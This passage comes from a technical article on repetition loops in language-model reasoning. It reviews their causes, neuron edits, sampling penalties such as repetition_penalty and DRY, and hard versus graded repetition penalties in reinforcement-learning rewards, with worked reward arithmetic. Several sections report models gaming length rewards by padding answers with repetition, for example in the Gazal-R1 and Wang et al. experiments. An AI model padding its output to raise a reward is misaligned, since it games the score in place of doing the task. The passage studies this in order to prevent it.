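| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

The last three rows are the most informative because the OpenThinker3 models learned from reasoning that QwQ-32B had written, a method known as distillation. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so the extra loops must come from errors in learning. Most models also looped more on hard problems. The smaller OpenThinker3 model's rate was 51% on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception, because they often found the answer to an easy problem and then kept writing that they were about to present it.

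Pipis and colleagues propose two explanations. In the first, the model cannot tell which next step is right, but it can always restate something it has already written. Suppose the teacher takes the right step with probability 0.7 and restates a fact with probability 0.3. If the student cannot tell the right step from four others, the best it can do is to spread the 0.7 evenly, which gives each step 0.14. Restating the fact is now the most likely choice, so greedy decoding selects it, returns to the same point and selects it again. In general, if the teacher restates with probability p and the student cannot tell n steps apart, each step gets

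$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

and the student loops when this is less than p.

Pipis and colleagues tested this on a small model that had to navigate a graph with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the model reached the goal only 5.48% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, because it kept moving back and forth between the start and the junction. When the training examples also included wrong turns, a temperature of 1 raised the success rate to about 72%, but the model's routes were 2.74 times as long as a perfect learner's. The higher temperature got the model out of the loop, but the model still hadn't learned which branch was right, so they call temperature a stopgap.

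The second explanation needs only small errors. In the training examples, the five branches were equally likely, and the model learned these probabilities almost correctly. But it tended to favour the same branch each time it returned to the junction, so with greedy decoding it kept repeating the same wrong turn and succeeded in only 44% of cases. Sampling at any of the positive temperatures tested raised this to about 99%, with routes no longer than the teacher's. Changing the training examples to slightly favour unvisited branches also eliminated the loops, even with greedy decoding. These figures come from experiments that Pipis and colleagues reran after a reader found an error in the training set-up.

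A graph is much simpler than a mathematics problem, and there is less evidence from real reasoning. In one AIME problem, the smaller OpenThinker3 model got stuck repeating that the letters of a word were in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues took its text up to that point and sampled 50 continuations each from this student model and its teacher at a temperature of 0.7. They used GPT-5 to judge the continuations, and it found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's and one of the student's. This fits the first explanation, but it is a single example.

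If the first explanation is right, a repetition penalty can discourage restating but cannot teach the model which step to take instead. A reward for correct answers can teach this if the model sometimes finds the right step by chance. On problems the model never solves, the penalty may only replace one unproductive response with another.

A reward penalty may also have little to act on during training, because reinforcement learning usually samples responses at random, and random sampling produces few of these loops. The model could then still loop when someone later runs it with greedy decoding. In the only direct comparison, a Phi-4 model without reinforcement learning looped in 43% of responses at temperature 0, and one with a small amount of it looped in 45%. One pair of models is not conclusive, but it gives no sign that reinforcement learning removes such loops as a side effect.

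### Repairing a trained model

Some remedies try to repair a finished model that already loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies Google's Gemma 4 models, which often fail when asked for long lists of facts, such as every episode of a television series. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model listed the first 47 mostly correctly and then wrote "Volans" for every remaining entry.

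Researchers looked for neurons that made the looping token more likely and then changed those neurons' weights. In the smallest model, reversing the effect of one neuron eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 responses used to choose the edit. The edit worked less well on 96 responses to other prompts, where it removed five of the six loops but introduced three new ones, leaving four.

Editing more components reduced loops further. Across four models, loops on new responses fell from 46 to 12 out of 384, although most of the prompts were rewordings of the originals. With longer length limits, however, the largest model often replaced its loops with endless attempts to correct itself. The edit had made exact repetition less likely but had not supplied the facts the model lacked. On three difficult prompts, loops fell from 26 to 12 out of 48 responses, but responses that ended naturally also fell,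 from 16 to 10.

For comparison, Lazaridis and colleagues tried Antidoom, a training method from the company Liquid AI. It builds pairs of preferred and rejected continuations at the points where loops begin and trains the model to favour the preferred ones. No reward is involved, and so no penalty in a reward. On Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, training on such pairs gave these results for 400 prompts:

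| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Responses with loops | Responses that ended naturally |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 95 |
| Edit to 100 neurons | 104 | 166 |
| Preference training, stopped early | 0 | 189 |

This is the strongest evidence that training can remove loops without a reward penalty. The model's scores on general benchmarks did not fall. But of the 181 responses that had looped, 113 still ran to the length limit after preference training, so the model often failed to finish its answer even when it no longer looped.

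The method was also easy to overdo. When training continued through all the pairs, 26 responses looped, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 88% to 15%. On one of the Gemma models, the same procedure produced far fewer training pairs and left the number of loops unchanged at 18 out of 96.

### Controls at sampling

A developer can also leave the weights alone and prevent repetition while the model writes. The strictest method is n-gram blocking, which gives a token v zero probability if it would complete an n-gram that the text already contains:

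$$P(x_t = v) = 0 \quad \text{if } (x_{t-n+1}, \ldots, x_{t-1}, v) \text{ occurs in } x_{<t}$$

With n-gram blocking at n = 3, a model that has written "the cat sat" can never write "sat" after "the cat" again. Developers often use this method for summaries, which are short. In a long proof or a computer program, it would forbid many necessary phrases, because it blocks any repeated sequence of three words, whether it is part of a loop or the second mention of a person's full name.

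The `repetition_penalty` setting in Hugging Face's software is less strict. It works on logits, the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities. If a token has already appeared, its logit z becomes

$$z' = \begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ z \cdot \theta & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

where θ is the strength of the penalty. The rule treats positive and negative scores differently because dividing a negative score by θ would raise it and make the repeated token more likely.

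Dividing a repeated token's positive logit by θ makes the penalty depend on where the model's zero lies. As Hollows (2026) explains in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, that zero is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. Suppose a repeated token has a logit of 10 and an unused one has 8. With θ at 1.3, the repeated token drops to 7.7, below the unused one. If every logit were 9 points lower, putting these two at 1 and −1, the model's original probabilities would be the same, but the repeated token would drop only to 0.77 and stay above the unused one.

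The share of repeated tokens with positive logits varies widely among real models. It was 17% in GPT-2 and 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing code. The same setting of 1.3 therefore affects each model differently, and a value that works well on one may be too strong or too weak on another.

The penalty also damages text that has to repeat itself. JSON, a common format for data, uses the same brackets, commas and quotation marks throughout. If the correct token has appeared before and has a positive logit z, and the best alternative is unused and lies g points below it, the alternative wins under greedy decoding when

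$$g < z\left(1 - \frac{1}{\theta}\right)$$

With z = 20 and θ = 1.3, this happens whenever the gap is less than about 4.6 points, so the correct token can be almost 100 times as likely as the alternative and still lose. With θ = 1.1, the correct token loses only if it is less than about six times as likely.

Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON for 200 real specifications. Without a repetition penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid, compared with 95.5% at a penalty strength of 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. Applying the penalty to the logarithms of the probabilities, which are never positive, removed the dependence on the arbitrary zero and brought validity at 1.3 back to 97%. But this version suppresses repetition less at the same strength. On six of seven models, no strength up to 10 made it as effective against repetition as the original rule at 1.3.

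Lazaridis and colleagues found similar damage in computer code. They asked one of the smaller Gemma 4 models, E4B, for a long program in Rust. At a penalty strength of 1.30, 22 of 30 samples ran to the length limit, and at least 20 contained invented or invalid code. In one, the model wrote the nonexistent `writable!`, apparently because the penalty had made the correct `writeln!` less likely. All 30 samples were sound at 1.15, and the largest Gemma model had no trouble even at 1.30. The test used a single prompt, so 1.15 may not be safe for other programs.

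DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", is a sampling control that targets sequences instead of single tokens. It looks for the longest run of tokens at the end of the text that has also occurred earlier, and lowers the logit of any token that would extend the match. If the run has length L, the software subtracts

$$m \cdot b^{\,L-a} \quad \text{for } L \ge a$$

where m sets the overall strength, b determines how quickly the penalty grows, and a is the shortest run that counts. With m = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2, a run of two tokens costs 0.8 points, a run of five costs 4.3, and a run of ten costs 70, which practically forbids the next token. Because DRY subtracts from the logit instead of multiplying it, the position of zero does not matter. A single bracket can recur freely as long as the tokens before it differ. Long passages that must recur word for word, such as standard blocks of code,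 would still suffer.

### When the reward causes the repetition

Defenders of a reward penalty can accept that training data, learning errors and greedy decoding explain why a model loops after ordinary training, but reply that these causes do not explain repetition that a model picks up during reinforcement learning because it raises the score. In the captioning experiment by Ahn and colleagues, a model trained with the CLAP reward alone produced far less fluent captions than a model without reinforcement learning, and bad training data can hardly account for that difference.

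The evidence is less clear for length rewards. Yeo and colleagues saw more repetition when accuracy was low, but learning errors would also produce more loops on hard problems. The timing suggests that the reward was the cause, since their model began to pad its answers only after considerable training with a reward that padding could increase.

A model that rarely loops at the start of reinforcement learning might take longer to learn to do so. The update can reinforce only what the model samples, so DITTO or preference training beforehand would leave fewer repetitive responses to reinforce. But once such a response appears and scores above the group's mean, the update makes it more likely, even if the original data were clean. None of the studies above tested whether the effect of earlier treatment lasts under a reward that favours length.

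When the reward encourages repetition, treating repetition at its source means changing the reward. One way is to penalize copying, and another is to reshape the length reward, as Xin and colleagues did.

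## The case for a hard threshold and the case for a graded penalty

Developers who penalize repetition must also choose how the penalty grows with the amount of repetition, and published recipes differ. Wang, Yan and colleagues pair their length reward for mathematics with a hard threshold. *NPG-Muse* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses one, to train models on puzzles such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of airports. *HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2025) tests a graded penalty in a method for shortening solutions. *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025) combines the two forms in a medical model, with no penalty up to a limit and, beyond it, a penalty that depends on how repetitive the response is.

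| Scheme | Task | Unit counted | Rule | Size of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yan and colleagues | Mathematics | Sequences of 10 tokens | Hard threshold at 10 occurrences | 0.36 or 0.6 |
| *NPG-Muse* | Graph puzzles | Strings of at least 20 characters | Hard threshold at 5 repeats in a row | 1 |
| Adly and colleagues | Medical questions | Sequences of 3 words | Threshold plus slope, on the repetition ratio | No figures given |
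| Huang and colleagues | Mathematics | Sequences of 3 tokens | Graded, by the share of tokens in repeated sequences | Up to 1 |
| Hugging Face's reward function | Any | 3-grams in the manual's example | Graded | Up to 1 |
| SWIFT | Any | Sequences of 3 words by default | Graded | Up to 1 by default |
| Yeo and colleagues | Mathematics | Sequences of 40 tokens | Fixed charge for each repeated token | 0.05 per token |
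| *Logics-STEM* | Science and mathematics | n-grams | Graded, as a factor on the length reward | Up to the whole length reward |
| Ahn and colleagues | Audio captions | Single words | Graded, by the number of repeated words | 0.1 per word |

The hard thresholds in the table apply to fairly long sequences or require several repeats in a row, whereas most of the graded schemes count single words or 3-grams. This makes the published results difficult to compare. If a graded penalty on 3-grams does badly, that may be because 3-grams recur in any text, and a graded penalty on longer sequences might do better.

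### Ordinary repetition

The main argument for a hard threshold is that most text needs some repetition, and a model should lose no points for it. A proof returns to the same variables, and a medical answer names the same drug several times. Most of the repetition that Li and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia was useful.

Suppose a model writes two correct solutions to the same problem. One checks its answer by restating the equation and has a repetition ratio of 0.25. The other skips the check and has a ratio of 0.15. A graded penalty equal to the repetition ratio lowers their rewards from 1 to 0.75 and 0.85, so training favours the solution without the check. The reward for correctness cannot offset this difference, because both solutions receive the same amount. A hard threshold at 0.5 leaves both rewards at 1.

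A threshold also lets a developer target one particular fault. The *NPG-Muse* models became repetitive during fine-tuning on 9,000 graph solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. In the version built on Qwen3-8B-Base, the average response over 15 tests grew from 2,198 to 9,255 tokens, and on the easier mathematics tests the model repeated itself heavily and lost accuracy. During reinforcement learning, Wang, Chen and colleagues deducted 1 point when a string of at least 20 characters occurred five times in a row, a setting they chose after looking at real outputs. They did not want to penalize length itself, since a long response may contain reasoning that the problem requires.

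This penalty is small enough to preserve the order of the other rewards. An optimal solution earns 2 points, a valid but suboptimal one up to 0.5, and an invalid one −1. A response that opens with an explicit reasoning section earns 1 more. An optimal solution with a reasoning section and a loop therefore scores 2, still above the 1.5 that the best suboptimal solution can earn without a loop.

During reinforcement learning, the average response shortened to 5,002 tokens and average accuracy rose from 55.6% to 62.5%. Compared with a run that rewarded only fully correct solutions, the full reward shortened responses to graph problems from 11,910 to 7,931 tokens and raised accuracy from 49.2% to 51.1%. But the full reward also gave partial credit for suboptimal solutions and points for format, so the repetition penalty's contribution is unknown. Accuracy on the AIME contest problems fell during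 reinforcement learning, from 30.6% to 23.6% on the 2024 set. The training limit of 8,192 tokens per response may be partly responsible, since the fine-tuned model had averaged almost 13,000 tokens on those problems.

*NPG-Muse* describes its repetition rule in two ways, and the difference affects how well the rule spares ordinary repetition. The main text requires five repeats in a row, while the algorithm in the appendix counts occurrences anywhere in the response. The phrase "the total distance is" has 21 characters, and a model that compares several routes may write it a dozen times without ever looping. The rule in the main text would not penalize this repetition, but the algorithm would deduct a full point. If nearly every response to a problem repeats a phrase this way, the algorithm penalizes them all equally and no longer distinguishes loops from sound work.

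### A length reward with a hard threshold

Wang, Yan and colleagues tested a threshold in more detail. Their aim was to make a model try more approaches within a single response, and they measured this by the number of distinct ten-token sequences it wrote. The idea comes from count-based exploration, an older technique in reinforcement learning that gives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus is usually proportional to

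$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where N is the number of visits so far. It falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.71 on the second and 0.32 on the tenth.

This bonus is graded, since each further visit is worth a little less than the one before. Wang and colleagues nevertheless chose a hard threshold, which they describe as an approximation in line with the repetition penalty of RLPR, an earlier training method. They had also tried rewarding the number of distinct sequences directly, but the model soon produced meaningless text.

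Their penalty for redundancy is

$$R_{\text{red}} = -\beta \cdot \prod \mathbb{I}\left[N(s) > \Theta\right]$$

Here N(s) is the number of times the sequence s occurs in the response, Θ is the limit, and β is normally 0.6. The indicator 𝕀 is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Read literally, the product in the formula equals 1 only if every sequence in the response occurs more than ten times, so one unrepeated sentence would cancel the penalty. That rule would almost never apply, yet the penalty had a visible effect in the experiments even without the length reward. It more likely applies when any one sequence exceeds the limit. The formula for the total reward also multiplies R_red by β a second time. If the training program does the same, the penalty is 0.36 instead of 0.6. With either value, a correct but repetitive answer scores higher than any wrong answer.

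Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had not tuned for conversation. They trained it on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem, each at most 8,192 tokens long. Most runs used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits the update per response instead of per token.

In a pilot without the new rewards, the number of distinct sequences rose almost exactly in step with response length. This is nearly automatic, since most added tokens complete a sequence that the response does not yet contain. But the share of distinct sequences fell, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that the model was padding its responses with repetition. Longer texts also reuse more phrases for legitimate reasons, so the fall does not prove padding.

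The length reward and the penalty together raised average accuracy on five sets of competition mathematics problems under each training algorithm. "GRPO, looser limit" is a version of GRPO that lets a token's probability rise further in one update. The other tests cover science and general knowledge.

| Training algorithm | Mathematics, correctness reward only | Mathematics, with length reward and penalty | Other tests, correctness reward only | Other tests, with length reward and penalty |
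|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.6% | 46.9% | 63.0% | 65.7% |
| GRPO, looser limit | 49.9% | 52.6% | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| GSPO | 49.4% | 53.8% | 66.1% | 67.6% |

With GSPO, the gain in mathematics was larger for a 1.7-billion-parameter model (from 30.6% to 38.2%) and smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model (from 56.3% to 58.8%). A second round of training, with a limit of about 12,000 tokens, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 53.8% to 56.3%.

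Wang and colleagues trained with the length reward alone, the penalty alone, and both together. With the length reward alone, responses became extremely long and the share of distinct sequences fell sharply, although accuracy still improved. With the penalty alone, the share stayed high but responses remained short. With both, responses grew steadily longer without the same loss of variety, and accuracy was highest and most stable. The paper reports these results only as curves, so the size of the differences is uncertain. The results support adding a penalty to this length reward, but not choosing a hard threshold over a graded penalty, since no run used a graded one.

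The test of different limits used GRPO with the looser limit on updates. The AMC is a competition related to the AIME but easier, and OlympiadBench is a collection of olympiad problems.

| Occurrences allowed | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 86.4 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 25.2 | 22.2 | 49.9 |
| 6 | 86.0 | 55.4 | 65.4 | 29.2 | 21.5 | 51.5 |
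| 10 | 88.8 | 54.1 | 65.5 | 30.4 | 24.5 | 52.7 |
| 15 | 86.8 | 56.0 | 63.9 | 28.5 | 22.4 | 51.5 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a limit of 6 penalizes repetition that mathematics needs, such as restated variables and connecting words like "therefore", while a limit of 15 lets the model collect the length reward by repeating itself. The rule requires ten matching tokens in a row, so a restated equation could trigger it but a lone "therefore" could not.

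The pattern fits this explanation, but the differences are small. The limit of 10 beats the other two by 1.2 points on average but is the worst of the three on OlympiadBench. On MATH-500 it leads the limit of 6 by 2.8 points, or 14 problems out of 500, while chance gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points. Part of the evidence that a limit of 6 does harm is that accuracy on AIME 2025 fell 0.7 points below the baseline, which is about a fifth of a problem on a set of 30. There was also no run with the length reward and no penalty, so it is unclear how much of the gain over the baseline came from the penalty. All three limits improved on the baseline, which suggests that the exact number matters less than one might fear.

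Halving the penalty weight β to 0.3 made almost no difference to accuracy, though the larger weight produced shorter responses and made the model settle sooner on a narrower range of outputs. Even at the smaller weight, the penalty was larger than the reward a wrong answer could gain from padding, which helps explain why accuracy hardly changed. With the target length set 500 tokens above the untrained model's, a wrong answer could gain about 0.017 points by adding 500 tokens of padding. If the program applies β twice, a weight of 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.09, which is about five times that gain.

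### Repetition just below the limit

A hard threshold does not penalize repetition within the limit, even when it is plainly harmful. With a limit of ten occurrences, a response could contain ten copies of the same 800-token passage without penalty. It would have 8,000 tokens but only about 800 distinct ten-token sequences, a repetition ratio of 0.90. By contrast, a 20-token sentence on a loop would exceed the limit at the eleventh copy, after 220 tokens.

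The same calculation for limits of 6 and 15 gives ratios of about 0.83 and 0.93. The three limits Wang and colleagues compared are therefore nearly equivalent for copies of a whole passage, and differ mainly in how they treat short phrases and formulas. This may be another reason the results were so similar. Wang and colleagues offer no direct evidence that their model learned to stay just below a limit, and they present their explanation for the limit of 15 as speculation.

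A hard threshold has the opposite problem above the limit. A response that uses a sentence 20 times receives the same penalty as one that uses it 200 times, so the penalty gives the model no reason to prefer the less repetitive one. If all the responses to a problem exceed the limit, the fixed penalty has no effect, and a length reward then favours the longest response.

This may be why one of Wang and colleagues' experiments failed. They varied how many tokens a wrong answer had to add to its original length. Training was stable at 100 and 500 tokens. At 8,000, which in effect demanded the maximum length from the start, the model collapsed into loops and its reasoning deteriorated. The experiment used a variation on the full recipe, so the penalty should have been in force. A response that added all 8,000 tokens by looping would gain about 0.27 points from the length reward and lose 0.36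 or 0.6 to the penalty. Looping therefore put a response at a disadvantage as long as another response to the same problem stayed below the limit, but once every response looped, the penalty no longer counted against any of them. Wang and colleagues say only that the model could not yet reason at such lengths.

### What a graded penalty adds

With a graded penalty, less repetition always means a higher reward, other things being equal. Three responses with repetition ratios of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 would each lose 1 point under a hard threshold at 0.5. Under a graded penalty they would lose 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 points, so the model can learn from the least repetitive one even though all three are poor. This matters most for a model that already loops often. A graded penalty also has no threshold for the model to stay just below, and one extra repeat never causes a sudden large loss.

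The drawback is that the developer has to weigh the penalty against everything else in the reward. An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how badly this can go. Their method, HAPO, teaches a model to write shorter solutions. For each problem it keeps a record h of the shortest correct response so far in training. A response of length L then receives a length score based on

$$f = \cos\left(\min\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{h},\ \pi\right)\right)$$

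The score is positive for responses shorter than the record, zero at the record and negative beyond it, reaching −1 at twice the record. Huang and colleagues set a minimum of −0.7 for correct responses. They cap the score at 0 for wrong ones, so a wrong answer earns nothing for being short. A correct answer also earns 1 point.

If the record for a problem is 500 tokens, the rewards are as follows.

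| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 167 | 1.87 | 0 |
| 500 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | −1 |

Huang and colleagues designed the reward so that a correct answer always scores at least 0.3 and a wrong one at most 0.

In a supplementary experiment, they subtracted the share of the response's tokens that belong to repeated 3-grams from the reward, with a weight of 1. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 2,000 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last row comes from another experiment, which had no repetition penalty and set h to the average length of earlier correct responses instead of the shortest.

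| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.7 | 79.2 | 29.4 | 64.1 | 7,710 |
| HAPO | 79.1 | 81.1 | 26.6 | 62.2 | 3,937 |
| HAPO with repetition penalty | 73.6 | 73.1 | 17.7 | 54.8 | 3,394 |
| HAPO with average length as record | 74.5 | 74.9 | 18.3 | 55.9 | 3,523 |

The penalty reduced accuracy by about 5 points on GSM8K, 8 on MATH-500 and 9 on AIME 2024, while responses became 14% shorter on average. Huang and colleagues suspect the penalty was too strong and suggest a lower weight and longer n-grams.

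The reward arithmetic supports their suspicion. The repetition penalty can reach 1, while the gap between the worst correct answer and the best wrong one is only 0.3 without it. A correct solution that is twice as long as the record and has half its tokens in repeated 3-grams scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, while a short wrong answer with a repeated share of 0.1 scores −0.1. The penalty can thus break the rule that correct answers always score higher, most likely on hard problems, where correct solutions tend to be long. That would fit the larger losses on the harder tests.

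A second possible cause is that Huang and colleagues sampled only two responses per problem. With two different rewards, the mean lies halfway between them and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the advantages are always +1 and −1, regardless of the gap's size. If two correct solutions of equal length have repeated shares of 0.20 and 0.21, the update is as large as if the shares were 0.20 and 0.90. In this setting, a graded penalty loses its main benefit, which is separating slight from severe repetition, but it still penalizes ordinary repetition.

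A lower weight might therefore help less than Huang and colleagues hope. It would restore the priority of correct answers, because a penalty of at most 0.2 cannot close a gap of 0.3. But between two correct answers of similar length, even a tiny penalty could still determine which one ranks higher. Huang and colleagues met a similar problem with their length reward. Average accuracy was 62.2% with that reward at full weight and 66.0% without it. Weights of 0.5 and 0.1 gave 59.6% and 59.0%, although a reduced weight should have given a result between the first two figures. They suspected that the division by the standard deviation had partly offset the change in weight.

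The last row of the table suggests a third explanation, which is that the penalty may have lowered accuracy largely by pushing an already brief model to write even less, since a shorter text has fewer opportunities to repeat a 3-gram. Replacing the shortest length with the average also made HAPO shorten responses more aggressively, and accuracy fell almost as far as with the repetition penalty. Huang and colleagues do not report how repetitive the responses were with and without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty reduced repetition at all.

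Their reward also favoured short answers from the beginning, so the model had no reason to pad and the usual justification for a repetition penalty was missing. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the risks of weights and short n-grams than about graded penalties in general. It also can't be compared directly with the threshold that Wang, Yan and colleagues used, because they trained a different model to write longer answers, counted ten-token sequences instead of 3-grams, and sampled eight responses per problem instead of two. Neither group trained the same model with both forms of penalty.

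### The shape of the slope

A graded penalty can be nonlinear. In *OmniVL-Guard*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the shape of reward functions while training a model to detect forged images, text and video and to locate the altered parts. Ordinary GRPO improved the model's performance on the easy task of telling real from fake by about 36 points, but its accuracy at locating changes in images fell by 0.1.

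Their analysis concerns a function g that converts a measure of performance x into a reward. When performance on a task changes slightly, the effect on the advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{g'(x)}{\sigma}$$

where g′ is the slope of the function and σ the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With a straight line, the slope is the same for every response. With a curve such as g(x) = e³ˣ, the slope at x = 1 is about 20 times the slope at x = 0, so improvements count for most among responses that are already good. Shen and colleagues used this to strengthen the signal from difficult tasks. Their full method improved the location of changes in images by 3.2 points, in text by 19.1 and in video by 26.1. It also adjusted the weight of each task during training, so these gains do not measure the effect of the curve alone.

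The same curve would probably be a mistake for repetition. If x is 1 minus the repetition ratio, the reward is steepest for text that hardly repeats itself. The model would then gain most by removing the last few repeated phrases, which are the ones most likely to be useful, and comparatively little by shortening a severe loop. A perfect score is the goal in forgery detection, but the best repetition ratio is usually somewhat above zero. A repetition penalty therefore needs little or no slope at low ratios and a steeper slope at high ratios.

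### A threshold followed by a slope

The simplest penalty of that shape is zero up to a limit and rises steadily from there. For a repetition ratio r, a limit τ and a maximum penalty P_max, it can take the form

$$P(r) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r \le \tau \\ P_{\max}\cdot\dfrac{r-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } r > \tau \end{cases}$$

With τ at 0.5 and a maximum penalty of 1, two copies of "the cat sat on the mat" (a ratio of 0.40) receive no penalty, three copies receive 0.25 and ten copies receive 0.79. A hard threshold would give both three and ten copies a penalty of 1. Like a hard threshold, the threshold-plus-slope penalty does not penalize ordinary repetition, but it penalizes a mild excess less than an endless loop.

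The penalty in *Gazal-R1* belongs to this family. Adly and colleagues split each response into words, calculate the repetition ratio for 3-grams, and apply a penalty only when the ratio exceeds a threshold. The size of the penalty depends on the ratio and on a maximum penalty. They don't publish the threshold, the maximum penalty or the exact formula, so the penalty may start from zero at the threshold or jump to a higher value there. For example, a penalty of P_max · r above the threshold would fit their description. With the settings above, it would deduct nothing at a ratio of 0.50 but 0.51 at a ratio of 0.51, which would bring back much of the sudden jump that the slope is supposed to remove.

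Adly and colleagues trained Gazal-R1, a 32-billion-parameter model based on Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, to answer medical questions with step-by-step explanations. They first penalised long responses. The average response shrank from about 1,428 tokens to 245 before recovering to 465, and some of the short answers were poorly written or seemed to contain invented facts. They then adopted the cosine reward of Yeo and colleagues, which favours longer wrong answers. The model began to repeat phrases, which raised its score, so they added a repetition penalty.

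The finished model did slightly better than the version before reinforcement learning on three of four medical tests. Its score rose from 79.3% to 81.6% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, from 77.6% to 79.6% on PubMedQA and from 86.9% to 87.1% on MedQA, but fell from 72.3% to 71.9% on MedMCQA. These results give little evidence about the value of the repetition penalty, because Adly and colleagues never trained without it or with another form of it. Training also became unstable around step 526, when the model put double asterisks around nearly every word and added meaningless filler, and the penalty fluctuated sharply, though the model later recovered.

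A threshold-plus-slope penalty requires a developer to choose both a limit and a maximum. The developer can set the limit, τ, by measuring the repetition ratio of correct responses before training and choosing a value above the range in which most of them fall. If the limit is too low, the penalty behaves much like an ordinary graded penalty and penalizes useful repetition. If it is too high, the model can still pad its responses below the limit without penalty, as it can with a hard threshold, because the slope only softens the consequences of crossing the limit.

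## How the two schemes change what the model learns

Without a direct experiment, comparing hard thresholds with graded penalties depends partly on arithmetic. The illustrative calculations below use invented numbers. The hard threshold deducts 1 point from any response with a repetition ratio above 0.4. The graded penalty deducts the repetition ratio times a weight, which starts at 1.

### A group with right and wrong answers

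Suppose a model answers the same problem four times. Two answers are correct and earn 1 point each, and two are wrong and earn 0. The table shows each answer's group-normalised advantage.

| Answer | Repetition ratio | No penalty | Graded penalty | Hard threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| Correct | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | −1.00 | −0.54 | −0.30 |
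| Wrong | 0.60 | −1.00 | −1.36 | −1.51 |

Both penalties discourage the repetitive wrong answer most, but only the graded one distinguishes between the two correct answers. The repetitive answer also lowers the group's mean reward, so the other wrong answer is discouraged less than it would be without a penalty, especially with the hard threshold.

Correctness still matters most in this group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived a formula for how closely the advantage follows each term in a summed reward. For two terms it is

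$$\text{Corr}(R_1, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \text{Cov}(R_1, R_2)}{\sigma_1\,\sigma}$$

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the first term and σ that of the total. With the graded penalty, the correlation is 0.95 for correctness and 0.64 for repetition.

### A group in which every answer is correct

Now suppose all four answers are correct and their repetition ratios are 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16. In an answer with 500 3-grams, a difference of 0.02 is ten repeated 3-grams, about as many as a restated equation might add. The graded penalty leaves rewards of 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84, with a standard deviation of only 0.022. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by this standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The least repetitive answer is therefore reinforced more strongly than the best answer in the mixed group, which had an advantage of 1.11.

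A smaller weight makes no difference here. With a weight w and repetition ratios r, each reward is 1 − w·r, and the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{-w\,(r_i - \bar{r})}{w \cdot \text{std}(r)} = -\frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r̄ is the mean ratio. The weight cancels, so a penalty of 0.01 times the ratio has the same effect as one of 1 times the ratio. In the mixed group the weight does matter. Reducing it to 0.1 changes the advantages there to 1.02, 0.98, −0.95 and −1.05, which is almost the result with no penalty. A developer who lowers the weight to protect correctness thus weakens the penalty in mixed groups and leaves it at full strength in groups where every answer is correct.

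As the model improves, more groups contain only correct responses, and repetition alone decides which correct response becomes more likely. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight responses in a group are correct 43% of the time, and this rises to 92% if it solves the problem 99% of the time. When the model never solves a problem, every reward for correctness is zero, so repetition alone decides which wrong answer becomes more likely.

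Under the hard threshold, the four correct answers all score 1, so the formula is undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard software then sets the advantages to zero. This is reasonable when all four answers are good.

The size of a fixed penalty can also cancel out. If three correct answers have ratios of 0.39 and a fourth has 0.41, the advantages are 0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the fourth, whether the penalty is 1 point or 0.01. Small differences in ratio therefore have large effects under a threshold too, but only near the limit. This cancellation may be one reason Wang and colleagues saw almost no change in accuracy when they halved their penalty, since their main training algorithm calculates advantages as GRPO does.

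The closest published case concerns length. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) considers correct answers whose rewards a length penalty has spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation α/√12, so the shortest correct answer gets an advantage of

$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3}$$

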